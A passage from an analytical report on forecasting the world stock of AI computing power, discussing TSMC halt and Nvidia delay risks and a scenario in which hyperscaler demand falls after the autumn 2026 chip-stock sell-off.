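A trend line fitted to the logarithm of sales gives a range that extends further above the central forecast than below it, although a disruption would reduce sales. Equal distances above and below the line correspond to multiplying and dividing by the same factor. With a central forecast of 113 million and a factor of 1.5, the range extends 38 million below the centre and 57 million above it. The sales data since 2022 also include no long halt at TSMC, so we can't use the scatter around the line to estimate how likely one is.

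Averages also hide the risk of a disruption. Suppose, for illustration, that a six-month TSMC halt has a 3% chance in 2027 and a half-recovered Nvidia delay has a 15% chance. Together they lower the expected stock by only about 2 million H100e and barely change the median, but the halt would remove about 30 million if it happened. A halt with a 3% chance each year also has a 14% chance of happening at least once in five years, so leaving it out matters more in a forecast for 2031 than in one for 2027.

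Forecasts of the stock of computing power are more informative if they assume TSMC keeps operating and give the probability and effect of a halt separately. Readers who disagree about the risk of a blockade can then change that probability without rebuilding the rest of the forecast. Nvidia delays are common and small enough to include in the forecast's ordinary range.

### If demand falls instead

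As well as sharing supply, the designers depend for most of their sales on the same few buyers and on the same investors' confidence in AI. That confidence weakened in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, which is dominated by technology shares, fell 5.5% on 5 November, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, 2026). *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that the main index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

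Orders had not followed share prices down by early December. Twelve days after the November fall, Nvidia raised its forecast for fiscal 2028, and it had called its earlier outlook "supply-constrained". But share prices can affect later orders, because further growth in the hyperscalers' spending depends on lenders and shareholders.

If the hyperscalers' budgets stay flat in 2027 instead of growing by half, the spending method gives world sales of about 40 million H100e instead of 60 million, assuming the usual 30% improvement in compute per dollar. Nvidia's high margin leaves it room to cut prices, but that would recover only part of the lost sales. In 2025 the hyperscalers spent about $40,000 per H100e, of which about $13,100 went to the chips. Halving the price of every chip would reduce the total cost by about 16% and raise sales to 48 million. The stock at the end of 2027 would then be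 99 million, compared with 111 million if budgets had grown.

Nvidia would still owe its suppliers. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* notes that the company's commitments make it more exposed to financing problems and to customers who can't pay. If revenue stayed at about $424 billion a year, Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments would cover more than three years of products. It would have to build up stock, renegotiate or pay for parts it didn't need, and the cost would be much larger than the charge for the H20.

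A fall in demand would probably lower forecasts for 2028 and 2029 more than those for 2027. Factories already under construction would still open, but TSMC and the memory makers would postpone the next ones and switch some capacity back to chips for phones and computers. If demand for AI then recovered, chip designers would have to wait for suppliers to expand again. TSMC's past caution would look justified, and it might ask customers for larger commitments before building more.
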